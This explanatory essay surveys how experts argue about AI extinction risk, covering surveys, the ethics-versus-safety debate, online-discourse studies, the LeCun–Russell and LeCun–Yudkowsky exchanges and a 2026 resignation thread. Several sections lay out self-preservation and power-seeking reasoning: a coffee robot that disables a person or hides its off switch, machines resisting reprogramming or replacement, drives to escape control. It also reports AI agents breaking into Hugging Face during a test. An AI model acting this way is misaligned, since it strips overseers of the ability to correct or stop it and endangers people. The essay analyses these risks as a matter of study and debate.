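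The broad result is still believable, partly because Field reached a similar one by a different method. Pessimists on the podcast most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AIs lack dangerous drives because people design them. This disagreement resembles the division between agents and tools. An adversarial collaboration among forecasters and AI specialists also traced much of the disagreement to differing forecasts and views about causes.

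### Ethics against safety

The analysis includes jobs and relationships because some critics say that experts should be debating those subjects instead of extinction. This complaint led to a popular picture of two hostile camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". The picture became familiar in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Researchers who worked on AI's existing harms objected that the letter drew attention to speculative ones.

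Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the "ethics" and "safety" camps are stereotypes. The stereotypical ethics camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and sees claims about powerful AI as hype. The stereotypical safety camp believes those claims, cares about extinction and looks for technical solutions. But many people in both groups want stronger regulation, doubt that AI companies are committed to responsibility and worry about competition between them. Experts also disagree about open models, the concentration of power and whether anyone can measure intelligence, and their answers don't line up neatly with either camp.

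Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two opposing groups is harmful as well as inaccurate. When people sort themselves into two groups, fewer of them hold a mixture of views, and they less often hear an unwelcome point from someone they trust. For example, an ethics researcher who takes extinction risk seriously can explain the safety camp's views to colleagues who would ignore Yampolskiy.

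They acknowledge real differences between the groups, and say the main one is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. People who consider this nearly impossible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, and may doubt the motives of those who ask for it. The groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers often aim to protect the largest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off.

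Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, agrees that the probability of catastrophe is central, but he describes the conflict as more one-sided. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected each camp to be telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. His survey of the literature is informal. Safety had much of the press attention in 2023, and the imbalance might exist because people who feel ignored have more reason to complain.

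Häggström cites two early studies that suggest attention to AI safety does not take attention away from AI ethics. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after the open letters on extinction, although many other things changed that year. In the other, an experiment, people who first learned about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling AI ethics problems. Neither study settles the matter, but the claim that safety crowds out ethics needs better evidence than its supporters usually offer.

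The surveys offer little support for the two-camp picture. If nearly everyone belonged to one of two camps, estimates of existential risk would cluster near zero and around some much higher figure. But in the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers gave answers from 10% up to 25%. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. They may think the public debate exaggerates a real problem, which is a sensible view that belongs to neither camp.

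An October 2026 poll by the trade publication Cybernews tests the picture more directly because it covers several kinds of danger. It surveyed 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic disruption and concentrated power, and fewer still chose misalignment. Yet more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century at 10% or higher. At least a tenth of the researchers must therefore consider a catastrophe that likely while naming something other than misalignment as the main danger.

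Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* also reports that 48.5% of the same researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 63.7% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk within five years. At least 12% must therefore have held both opinions. With only 103 respondents, the poll is too small to show whether malicious use worries researchers more than structural effects do, since chance could explain the gap.

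So "ethics against safety" doesn't describe AI researchers in general well, though it may fit the people who argue about it most, whom none of these surveys singled out. A better test would ask each respondent to rate both present harms and extinction. If the camps are real, people who rate one highly should rate the other low.

### What researchers have measured online

Research on online talk about AI has mostly measured its tone. The largest recent study, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers 931,640 Reddit posts made between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 of the site's communities. Four of these discuss AI in general. The other 21, which the researchers call polarized, exist to support, oppose or debate it. The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it was "likely to make you leave a discussion". Criticism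 of an AI company didn't count unless it was insulting.

After deleted and very short posts were removed, 30.0% of posts in the polarized communities were labelled toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. A language model did most of the labelling. In a sample of 766 posts that people had also labelled, about a quarter of the posts the model labelled toxic were not, and it missed about a fifth of those that were. These errors partly cancel out and are much too small to explain a sevenfold difference.

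Toxic posts also had different targets. In communities that support AI, 67.2% of them attacked people who oppose it, while 46.5% of those in communities that oppose AI attacked people who support it. Toxic posts in the general communities mostly attacked AI systems and companies. Big news events brought many more posts to the polarized communities but didn't noticeably raise the share that were toxic. Around the launch of an OpenAI image generator in March 2025, for example, posts rose by 141%, while the toxic share stayed around 30%.

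All 25 communities are on Reddit and use much the same software, so the platform's design can't explain most of the gap between them. Their purposes, members and moderators are more likely causes. The study didn't vary ranking, so it doesn't show that ranking is harmless. But a researcher comparing a hostile community on one platform with a friendly one on another could easily mistake a difference in membership for an effect of the platforms.

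The finding is weak evidence about experts because the polarized communities are open to anyone, and several of the largest are about AI-generated art. A community called AIDangers supplied only about 2% of the polarized posts that Zhang and colleagues labelled, and they left out comments, where most replies to an argument would be. Toxicity and dislike of opponents are also poor measures of the quality of reasoning.

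*Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), an older study, did compare experts with other users. It examined about 200,000 tweets with AI hashtags from February 2017, along with tweets by 9,851 people identified as experts. To find these experts, Manikonda and Kambhampati started with 100 known experts, looked at whom they followed, and kept accounts whose profiles contained words such as "researcher" or "vision". They then analyzed the tweets with software that counts emotional words. Both groups sounded positive about AI, but Manikonda and Kambhampati concluded that the experts were more negative than the other users.

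That conclusion depends on how one reads the scores. The experts scored higher than general users for negative words (0.60 against 0.25), but also for positive words (3.25 against 0.82). They used about five positive words for every negative one, while general users used about three. One could just as fairly conclude that the experts were more emotional, or that they were more positive. The difference in subject is easier to interpret. General users tweeted most about how automation would affect the future (37% of their AI tweets), while experts tweeted most about building AI systems (25%). Anyone who followed AI experts on Twitter in 2017 would therefore have read more about building AI than about humanity's future.

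In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) designed a way to see whether an event changes the tone of the debate. They identified people who had tweeted about the 2023 pause letter, then collected those people's tweets about ChatGPT from before and after it. Software scored each tweet from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Following the same people is an improvement because new arrivals can't then account for a change in tone. But the method leaves out quote posts, in which a user adds a comment to someone else's post, because the comment can reverse the meaning of the original. It therefore misses a good deal of the mockery and rebuttal on X.

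A sentiment score also couldn't detect the kind of disagreement LeCun and Yampolskiy have, because "this would be a disaster, but it won't happen" and "this will happen, and it would be a disaster" contain nearly the same words.

### The missing study

None of the studies described so far links a platform's design to the quality of expert argument about AI risk. The feed experiments studied ordinary users, the surveys didn't record what experts read or posted, and the Reddit study measured rudeness among the public.

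Researchers could get better evidence by applying the method of *Why They Disagree* to people who have discussed the same question both on X and in long interviews. They could count how often each speaker leaves a premise unstated and check whether replies address a root divergence or a side issue. On the podcast, about three-quarters of conclusions relied on an unstated premise, even though guests had hours to explain themselves. If the share on X were much higher, readers there would have to guess at more of the argument.

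That comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of ranking, because posts are short and people choose what to say where. To isolate it, researchers could follow experts' replies on X before and after it changes its ranking weights, as it did repeatedly in 2026, and compare them with the same people's replies on a platform that made no change. Getting the posts would be difficult, since X has ended the free academic access that Jess and Bayhan used. The analysis could be fairly small. Two doctoral students worked through the arguments of thirty speakers by hand to check the podcast study's models, and a sample of that size would include many of the best-known people in the dispute.

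## Case records: experts arguing on Facebook and Twitter

A few arguments between well-known researchers survive almost word for word, so readers can check who answered whom. The two fullest records both involve Yann LeCun of Facebook (now Meta), who argued with several other scientists on Facebook in 2019 and with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter in 2023. Yudkowsky is a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

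People who worry about AI risk preserved both exchanges. Ben Pace copied the 2019 comments into a post on a web forum where most members share that worry, fixed some typos and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted. Another member compiled the 2023 exchange and called LeCun's position "obvious nonsense" in his commentary. The words are the participants' own, but LeCun's critics chose what to keep and wrote most of the commentary.

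### The coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article in Scientific American called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some animals but nobody has to build into a machine. LeCun posted a link to the article on Facebook.

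The commenter Elliot Olds raised instrumental convergence, writing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then put the argument into mathematical form as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of each result. His robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, but it has a button that disables the person. Even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct, the plan with the highest expected reward includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

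The table below works through the example using invented numbers, with a reward of 1 for the coffee and a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. The last two columns add objections that Zador and LeCun later raised.

| What the robot does | Russell's case | People stop a violent robot 5% of the time | Harming a person costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
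| Disables the person | 1.00 | 0.95 | −9.00 |
| Hides the off switch | not possible | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He has a point, since violence scores worst in the third column, but that result depends on the chance of a switch-off. If the chance were 10%, violence would again score higher than leaving the person alone, by 0.95 to 0.90. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself just as well without killing, for example by putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

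LeCun mainly objected that builders would put safeguards into the objective, as in the last column. A large enough penalty stops the robot from hurting anyone, but the robot still gains by hiding the switch. Builders could penalise that too, once they thought of it. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many such caveats to add one by one, and that people have strong financial reasons to use AI before they have made it safe enough.

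### Five objections and their answers

The transcript shows no reply from LeCun to Olds. He responded at length after Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, asked what he thought of Russell's point. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it a moronic objective, and he gave five reasons.

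| LeCun's reason | Answer in the thread |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off | No direct answer, though Olds's stock trader has a goal that never ends |
| Only very stupid builders would leave out safeguards | Russell said builders give machines the wrong objective all the time, as when social media systems maximise clicks |
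| Builders can add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaves | Bengio said that mistakes cost more as systems gain power, and leave less time to react |
| Any machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human | No direct answer |
| A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power | Bengio, interpreting a remark of Russell's, said the second machine would have weapons and could have a bad objective too |

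The first reason is correct about Russell's example but doesn't help with goals that have no end point. Russell could have conceded it without weakening his argument. Instead, when Zador asked who said that disabling the person was the optimal solution, Russell asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 wasn't 4, then, because the answer would be different if the 2 were a 3. Zador replied that X + Y = 4 also has the solution 642 and −638, but it isn't a natural one. Russell was right about the model he had defined, and Zador was right that the model leaves out most of what would matter in the real world.

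Then the two sides stopped answering each other's arguments. Russell wrote that the behaviour he feared had nothing to do with emotions, so it was beside the point to argue that nobody needs to build emotions in. LeCun said he couldn't tell whether Russell was addressing him or Zador, then rejected the idea that emotions of survival would inevitably lead to dangerous behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of what Russell had said. Each accused the other of "completely missing the point". LeCun compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to build. But they disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build the equivalent of brakes for AI, and neither had yet given much of a reason for his view.

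### Bengio as facilitator

Bengio said, generously, that they were making progress towards a healthy debate, and he summarised it. He listed each side's claims and the other side's replies in order, with names. He noted that Russell hadn't explicitly answered the proposal for defensive robots, and he labelled his own reading of Russell's view as an inference. He then suggested that the crux might be that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the value alignment problem (making a machine's objectives match human values), while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk.

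Neither side had given that number. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Two people could agree on the 0.1% and still disagree about whether to go ahead, and more evidence about machines wouldn't remove that disagreement.

The argument improved after the summary. Zador agreed with much of the summary and wrote that value alignment is important and unsolved. LeCun argued that the problem is manageable because people have corrected bad objectives for millennia by teaching children and passing laws, and a machine should be easier to correct because its builders can change its objective directly. He added that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because side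 effects had appeared and the company had corrected them.

LeCun also claimed that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. The claim was precise enough that a single counterexample could refute it, and Russell offered one. He wrote that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, but that they pursued profit and outwitted everyone else over climate change. Whether climate change threatens human existence is debatable, and Russell said only that many people argue it is an existential or near-existential threat. LeCun didn't address the example in his next comments.

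A more technical exchange went better. LeCun suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to defeat our attempts to set their objectives, we could build equally clever systems to set the objectives for us. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fake images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio took the comparison seriously and showed where it fails, in terms LeCun knew well. He replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a program trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing only one kind of output.

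LeCun later listed what he thought everyone accepted: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He wrote that they might disagree over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that "somehow" couldn't be modified.

This is the best statement of the crux in the thread, and the coffee robot example could explain the "somehow". A robot that gets points only for coffee will get none if someone reprograms it to make tea, so it has a reason to prevent the reprogramming. If Russell is right, a machine could resist correction without its builders adding a separate defect by mistake. No one in the transcript makes that connection, and without it LeCun could reasonably see an unmodifiable machine as just another piece of bad engineering.

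LeCun also argued that without even a hint of a design for autonomous AI, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that nobody needs to know how a future machine will pursue its objective to see that a wrong objective would cause trouble. LeCun replied that no good design existed for a machine that devises new strategies for its objective in the real world. OpenAI's agents did something very close to that when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so his premise is much weaker now than it was in 2019. The break-in shows that a leading company hadn't got its safeguards right, but it doesn't show whether safeguards will be easy once engineers understand such systems.

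On the five tests, the thread did best at finding the crux, and it contained some precise claims. Each side answered some of the other's arguments and missed others. No one said they had changed their estimate. Zador's remark that alignment is unsolved was a useful concession, but he may have thought so all along.

The thread improved the argument but did little to bring the improved version to a wider audience. Two weeks later, The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reprinted Russell's example and LeCun's five reasons. It linked to Pace's transcript but left out Bengio's summary and LeCun's list of shared premises. It concluded that whether to worry depends on how you frame the question. Someone who read only the article would have seen the argument as it stood before the participants worked out what it was about.

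### The confusion Turner found

The safety researcher Alex Turner spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence and hadn't finished when the thread appeared. More than a year later, he reviewed the thread for the forum's selection of its best posts of 2019 and recommended leaving it out. He didn't think the participants had significantly changed their minds, and he called the debate "really, really confused".

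In his view, everyone had missed that to say whether a machine would seek power, one must first specify its environment and how likely it is to have each possible objective. Then one can ask how probable it is that seeking power is the best way to achieve its objective. (If the worry is about what machines learn in training, the question is how probable it is that they learn to seek power.) Russell and Zador had both been discussing this probability without defining it. Russell had shown that power-seeking is optimal for one objective in one environment, and Zador had guessed that the cases in which killing everyone is optimal are close to "a set of measure 0", meaning that they have practically no probability.

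A small example shows what a definition adds. Suppose a machine can end up in one of four states, one in which it is off and three in which it is on and doing different things. Its objective gives each state a score, but we don't know the objective, so we draw all four scores at random from the same range. Each state is then equally likely to score highest, so the machine does best by staying on in 75% of cases. With 99 states in which it is on, the figure is 99%. We don't have to assume a survival instinct, only that being on keeps more possibilities open than being off.

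But engineers don't choose objectives at random. LeCun and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi had been saying throughout that people would choose them with care, and Turner granted that the original article was right to ask why an objective we choose must reward power-seeking. If engineers could reliably pick objectives from the remaining 1%, the 99% wouldn't matter. So his framing clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because the two sides would assign different probabilities to the objectives. Turner also had a stake in his conclusion, since he was recommending the kind of mathematics he had been working on. His criticism still seems right about Russell and Zador, but it is a little unfair to Bengio, who did give a probability of 99.9%.

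Turner had picked out one of LeCun's remarks as an example of bad reasoning. LeCun had argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans, which don't live in groups, would try to dominate others. When a reader asked what was wrong with that, Turner replied that orangutans show that a mind can lack a drive for power, but engineers may not be able to build that kind of mind, and it might not stay that way as it became more capable. He then wrote a stronger version of LeCun's argument: since we will be trying to build machines that don't seek power, why expect them to turn out more like humans than like orangutans? On reflection, he said, he wouldn't have singled the remark out for such strong ridicule. This was a small change of mind, but he gave a reason for it, and the original thread had produced nothing similar.

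Other readers of the transcript thought the dispute was really about how to do research. LeCun has had great success by trying things, fixing what goes wrong and working out the theory afterwards. Russell wants the theory first, at least where a failure could be final. This difference explains why each man found the other's position so odd. LeCun's record in AI doesn't settle the matter, because trial and error can be a bad way to make a machine safe even if it is the best way to make it work.

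### LeCun and Yudkowsky

LeCun had already described the kind of machine he had in mind when he argued with Yudkowsky in April 2023. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those with the lowest predicted cost. A fixed module, the "intrinsic cost", produces a single number for how uncomfortable each situation is. A second module, which can learn, estimates future discomfort. Engineers could make the first module's number rise when the machine is overheating or handling a dangerous tool, and fall when it is with people or sees that they are happy. What engineers put into the intrinsic cost determines how the machine behaves.

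LeCun calls machines of this kind objective-driven and says they will be safe and steerable. In posts quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that evolution hardwired humans for dominance or submission, whereas "AI assistants will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate." Elsewhere he wrote more cautiously that he expected alignment to be manageable and less difficult than many people claimed, but that this was speculation until someone had a design for human-level AI.

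The paper says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. In 2019 LeCun said that people must be able to update objectives when something goes wrong. The two statements are compatible if engineers correct the machine only through the part that learns. But then an error in the intrinsic cost would remain until someone replaced the machine, and a machine that expected a replacement to raise its costs would have a reason to resist.

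Yudkowsky has long held that a capable machine will pursue whatever objective it has, and that the hard part is giving it one that matches what people want. LeCun replied, as he had argued in 2019, that humans already set objectives for companies, which are more capable than any individual, by writing laws.

Yudkowsky questioned whether a company is superintelligent in the relevant sense. He granted that Meta's employees could overrun a lone defender if everyone had a spear, but he doubted that all of them together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. He added that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat a huge team of players led by four grandmasters. A reader of the transcript objected that most work is more like an army than a chess game, because more people can do more things at once.

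They are probably both right, and the distinction matters to LeCun's argument. A company can build more cars than any individual, but it may not be able to find a legal loophole that its cleverest lawyer would miss. Laws have had to restrain large organisations, but never one far more ingenious than everyone who writes and enforces the laws. They haven't always restrained large organisations either. The East India Company, an early corporation, raised armies and ruled much of India.

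Corporate law also gives no guidance on what to put in the intrinsic cost, which Yudkowsky thinks is the difficult part. Steve Byrnes treats that question in detail outside Twitter, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He goes through the drives suggested in LeCun's paper, some of which would work against human control. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it from recharging, and a curious machine has a reason to escape the control of people who might leave it bored.

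Byrnes then considers the drives meant to make the machine kind. The paper doesn't explain how to build them, so he guesses that people would label video clips for joy, praise and pain, and engineers would train a program to reproduce the labels. A machine that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin, so that they thanked it deliriously, might score very well. The program could also misjudge scenes unlike any in its training, which is a common weakness, but this machine would tend to find those errors because it searches for whatever scores best. Byrnes grants that LeCun may have had something else in mind and that a solution probably exists, since most human brains produce kindness somehow. He also thinks LeCun is better qualified than most people to look for it. His essay comes from the critics' side, but it addresses LeCun's actual proposal and makes claims that could be shown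 to be wrong.

### From the claim to the person

On Twitter the argument moved to the harm each man was doing. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering that hurt people, including teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a senior employee of Facebook and had contributed to a lot of teenage depression himself, though he added that this wouldn't excuse his own conduct.

LeCun's concern had some basis. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes members of an online group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, one of whom had trouble sleeping and eating. These are a few anecdotes from people who had joined a campaign, so they don't show how common such distress is. They are a good reason to talk about the danger carefully, but they tell us nothing about how large it is. The same goes for Facebook's effect on teenagers. (It could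 have served as an example of a company that law had failed to restrain, which would have been a reply to LeCun's argument, but Yudkowsky used it against LeCun instead.)

Around the same time, LeCun wrote that scientists learn to avoid fooling themselves by doing a PhD and getting their work through peer review. Yudkowsky has no degree, so this was an argument about who deserves to be heard. Some of the forum's discussion of the transcript was no better. The transcript's compiler accused LeCun of bad faith, one member called him a troll, and others suggested that his salary prevented him from understanding the problem or that he was writing with Meta's personnel department in mind. A few members objected, and one pointed out that LeCun had a rough plan for safety and saw it as an engineering problem like making airliners safe.

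The forum did correct one error. The compiler had written that LeCun saw zero threat from smarter-than-human AI. A reader checked the link and found that the post didn't say so, and the compiler said he would edit the line. Others then looked for evidence and found LeCun saying that, at worst, nobody would work out how to make such machines safe, so nobody would deploy them. The first reader agreed that this implied far too low a risk, but he distinguished saying there is no threat from saying people will see the threat and stop. The two sides can still discuss the second claim, including how much warning there will be and whether a company like Meta would really stop.

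The bystander's statement of the crux is better than anything in the surviving parts of the Twitter exchange, and it also makes LeCun's claim testable. The claim assumes that a machine does no serious harm before its makers decide whether to release it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. The damage was nowhere near existential, but a decision not to deploy them would have come too late to prevent it.

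The Twitter exchange fails most of the five tests. LeCun was at least clear when he called a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, "utterly impossible". But neither man conceded anything, and the correction about "zero threat" appeared on the forum, where LeCun's followers were unlikely to see it.

### Friends and colleagues

LeCun's dispute with Gary Marcus, a psychologist who criticises deep learning, was more about how far the method could go than about its danger. They were arguing about this on Twitter by 2018. Marcus wryly recounts the feud in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*. The two had been friendly and shared a stage several times in the mid-2010s. By the end of 2022 they had traded insults, neither wanted to speak to the other, and someone had "very briefly" contemplated a libel suit. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Marcus noticed that LeCun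 was criticising it in much the same way he would have. He published a set of questions and answers almost entirely in LeCun's words, to show how well they would pass for his own.

This is Marcus's account, and he likes being right, so it may be biased. If it's accurate, the two had come to agree on a lot while their personal relations were at their worst, and a reader who judged by tone would have overestimated their disagreement. They may not have persuaded each other, since they could have come to agree because a new product came out that both found overrated.

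LeCun and Bengio have a much closer connection, having shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Geoffrey Hinton (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Yet in April 2023 LeCun wrote on Facebook that neither Bengio nor Hinton saw any significant probability that AI would kill us all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause and had written that nobody could be certain such AI tools wouldn't be catastrophic for society. He added that Hinton had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun answered that Bengio was worried about political, economic and environmental disruption, and probably not about a hard takeoff.

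Aaronson's quotations didn't quite refute LeCun, because "not inconceivable" is compatible with a very low probability and a catastrophe for society needn't kill everyone. Asking Bengio one question about a defined event would have settled the matter. LeCun and Bengio argued directly on Facebook in October 2023, after LeCun called on AI scientists who didn't believe in extinction scenarios to speak up. Bengio could no longer do what he had done in 2019, because he was now on one side of the argument.

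### What the better threads had in common

The 2019 thread had a facilitator, room for long comments and participants who knew each other professionally. The Twitter exchange had no facilitator and much shorter posts. The cases provide stronger evidence for some of the 2019 thread's three advantages than for others.

There is the least evidence that knowing each other helped the experts argue well. Marcus and LeCun had been friends, and that didn't prevent the insults. Knowing someone can also lead to grievances. In the 2019 thread, LeCun brought up an old magazine interview in which, he said, Russell had called him stupid. Room for longer comments probably helped more, although Russell's worst comment was as long as some of his best ones. He needed a full paragraph to define his robot, and Bengio's summary would have been hard to fit into a tweet.

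Bengio's facilitation is the best-supported explanation for the improvement, because the improvement followed particular things he did. Olds had asked LeCun to address instrumental convergence and got no visible reply. When Bengio asked about Russell's version of the same point, LeCun gave five reasons. Zador conceded explicitly in response to Bengio's summary. Bengio wasn't neutral, since he said he liked Russell's approach and found it hard to rule out machines that could defeat our safeguards. His views don't seem to have hurt the discussion, perhaps because he also agreed with LeCun that such machines weren't close and that the media's Terminator stories were misleading. His standing may have mattered as much as his method, and a stranger who posted the same summary might have got no more of an answer than Olds did.

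A handful of famous cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The two main exchanges differ in platform, year, participants and whether they had a facilitator. In 2019 few people outside the field were watching, and regulation wasn't imminent. By April 2023 ChatGPT was famous and thousands of people had signed a letter asking for a pause, so both men had more to lose by conceding a point. Bengio might not have been able to calm that argument. LeCun is also in every one of these disputes, so some of what they have in common may come from his style rather than social media.

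People also preserve arguments because they are important or entertaining, so a short, polite exchange that clears up a misunderstanding is rarely recorded. The cases therefore can't show how often experts' arguments on Facebook or Twitter go well, or whether these arguments were worse than the same people would have had in a seminar.

The transcripts also can't show a change of mind that happens after a thread ends. In 2019 Bengio thought that machines able to defeat our safeguards were probably not a near-term concern, but less than four years later he signed the pause letter. AI had advanced a great deal in between, which could easily explain the change on its own, but the record would look the same if Russell's arguments on Facebook had started him thinking.

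## The resignation thread of September 2026

Far more people saw Jacob Coxon's resignation thread than read LeCun's exchanges with his critics. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The thread had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post from 13 September, gives 169 million, about 28 times the figure for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. X counts repeat views, so the number of people who saw the thread is lower.

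### What Coxon and Hubinger claimed

In the thread's best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The rest of the thread contains more of an argument, and *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, on the Croatian site Dalmacija Danas, translated most of it. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't understood what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He objected to a private company starting such a gamble on its own. He was hopeful that American labs could agree on a pace of development, but he saw no sign that the world would avoid a global race. He thought preventing one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

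Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios the next day that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he feared the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. The two statements are consistent if joining the race is itself irresponsible, but someone who read only the first post could easily have thought he had witnessed wrongdoing. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private.

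Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the thread the same evening. Press versions of his estimate differ, but his own post resolves the differences. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes the post, in which Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet.

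Hubinger called Coxon correct, but Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves a little over four years, while Hubinger was looking ten years ahead. If the risk were 10% over ten years and the same every year, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if most of the danger comes later. Hubinger's estimate is still much more alarming than the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, which had no deadline and covered other outcomes besides extinction.

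### The first evening

amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article, gives the fullest timeline of how the thread spread. It draws partly on the work of Parker Thayer, an investigator who looked at the first people to repost the thread with a comment. The times are US Eastern.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:46 pm, 8 September | The Wall Street Journal publishes an exclusive story about the resignation |
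| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts the thread |
| By 8:19 pm | Three professional advocates share it: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project |
| About 8:31 pm | An AI safety specialist at Coefficient Giving, which funds such work, becomes the 14th person to share it with a comment |
| 9:27 pm | Hubinger endorses it |
| By about noon, 9 September | A US senator and a governor have cited it |

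The newspaper story shows that Coxon had spoken to a journalist in advance. He told CNN that he wrote the thread in a Google Doc with a friend and asked others to repost it so that it would go "a bit viral", according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026). He also told the Washington Post he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

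*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives an account that fits these facts. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, is a useful source because he thinks Coxon is sincere but rejects his conclusion. He suspects that Coxon told safety advocates about his plan in group chats, perhaps that morning, and asked them to amplify the thread. Lambert calls this normal practice and describes the result as opportunistic media coordination rather than a conspiracy. His main reason is that nobody involved seems to have expected such a large response. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made everything look better planned than it probably was.

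### The charge that it was staged

On the evening of 9 September, Elon Musk wrote on X that the affair looked like a setup. He added that he didn't think a post from a new account with almost no earlier activity had ever had such a reception. Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, called the posts and the reactions choreographed, and Musk then suggested that someone had laid the groundwork for a "psychological operation, for lack of a better term" (translated from Infobae's Spanish). Infobae, citing Forbes, reports that neither man offered evidence. Musk had an interest in the matter because he founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

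Coxon replied that he was real and that these were his real beliefs. He added that Musk could have asked xAI's researchers about him if he hadn't fired them. In another post, quoted in Ámbito's *Elon Musk criticó las declaraciones del exinvestigador de Anthropic*, Coxon urged Musk to join the discussion, since Musk had often talked about the dangers of advanced AI and about feeling compelled to take part in the race. Musk had questioned whether Coxon's case was genuine, but within days he agreed with part of it, endorsing the idea of pacing AI development.

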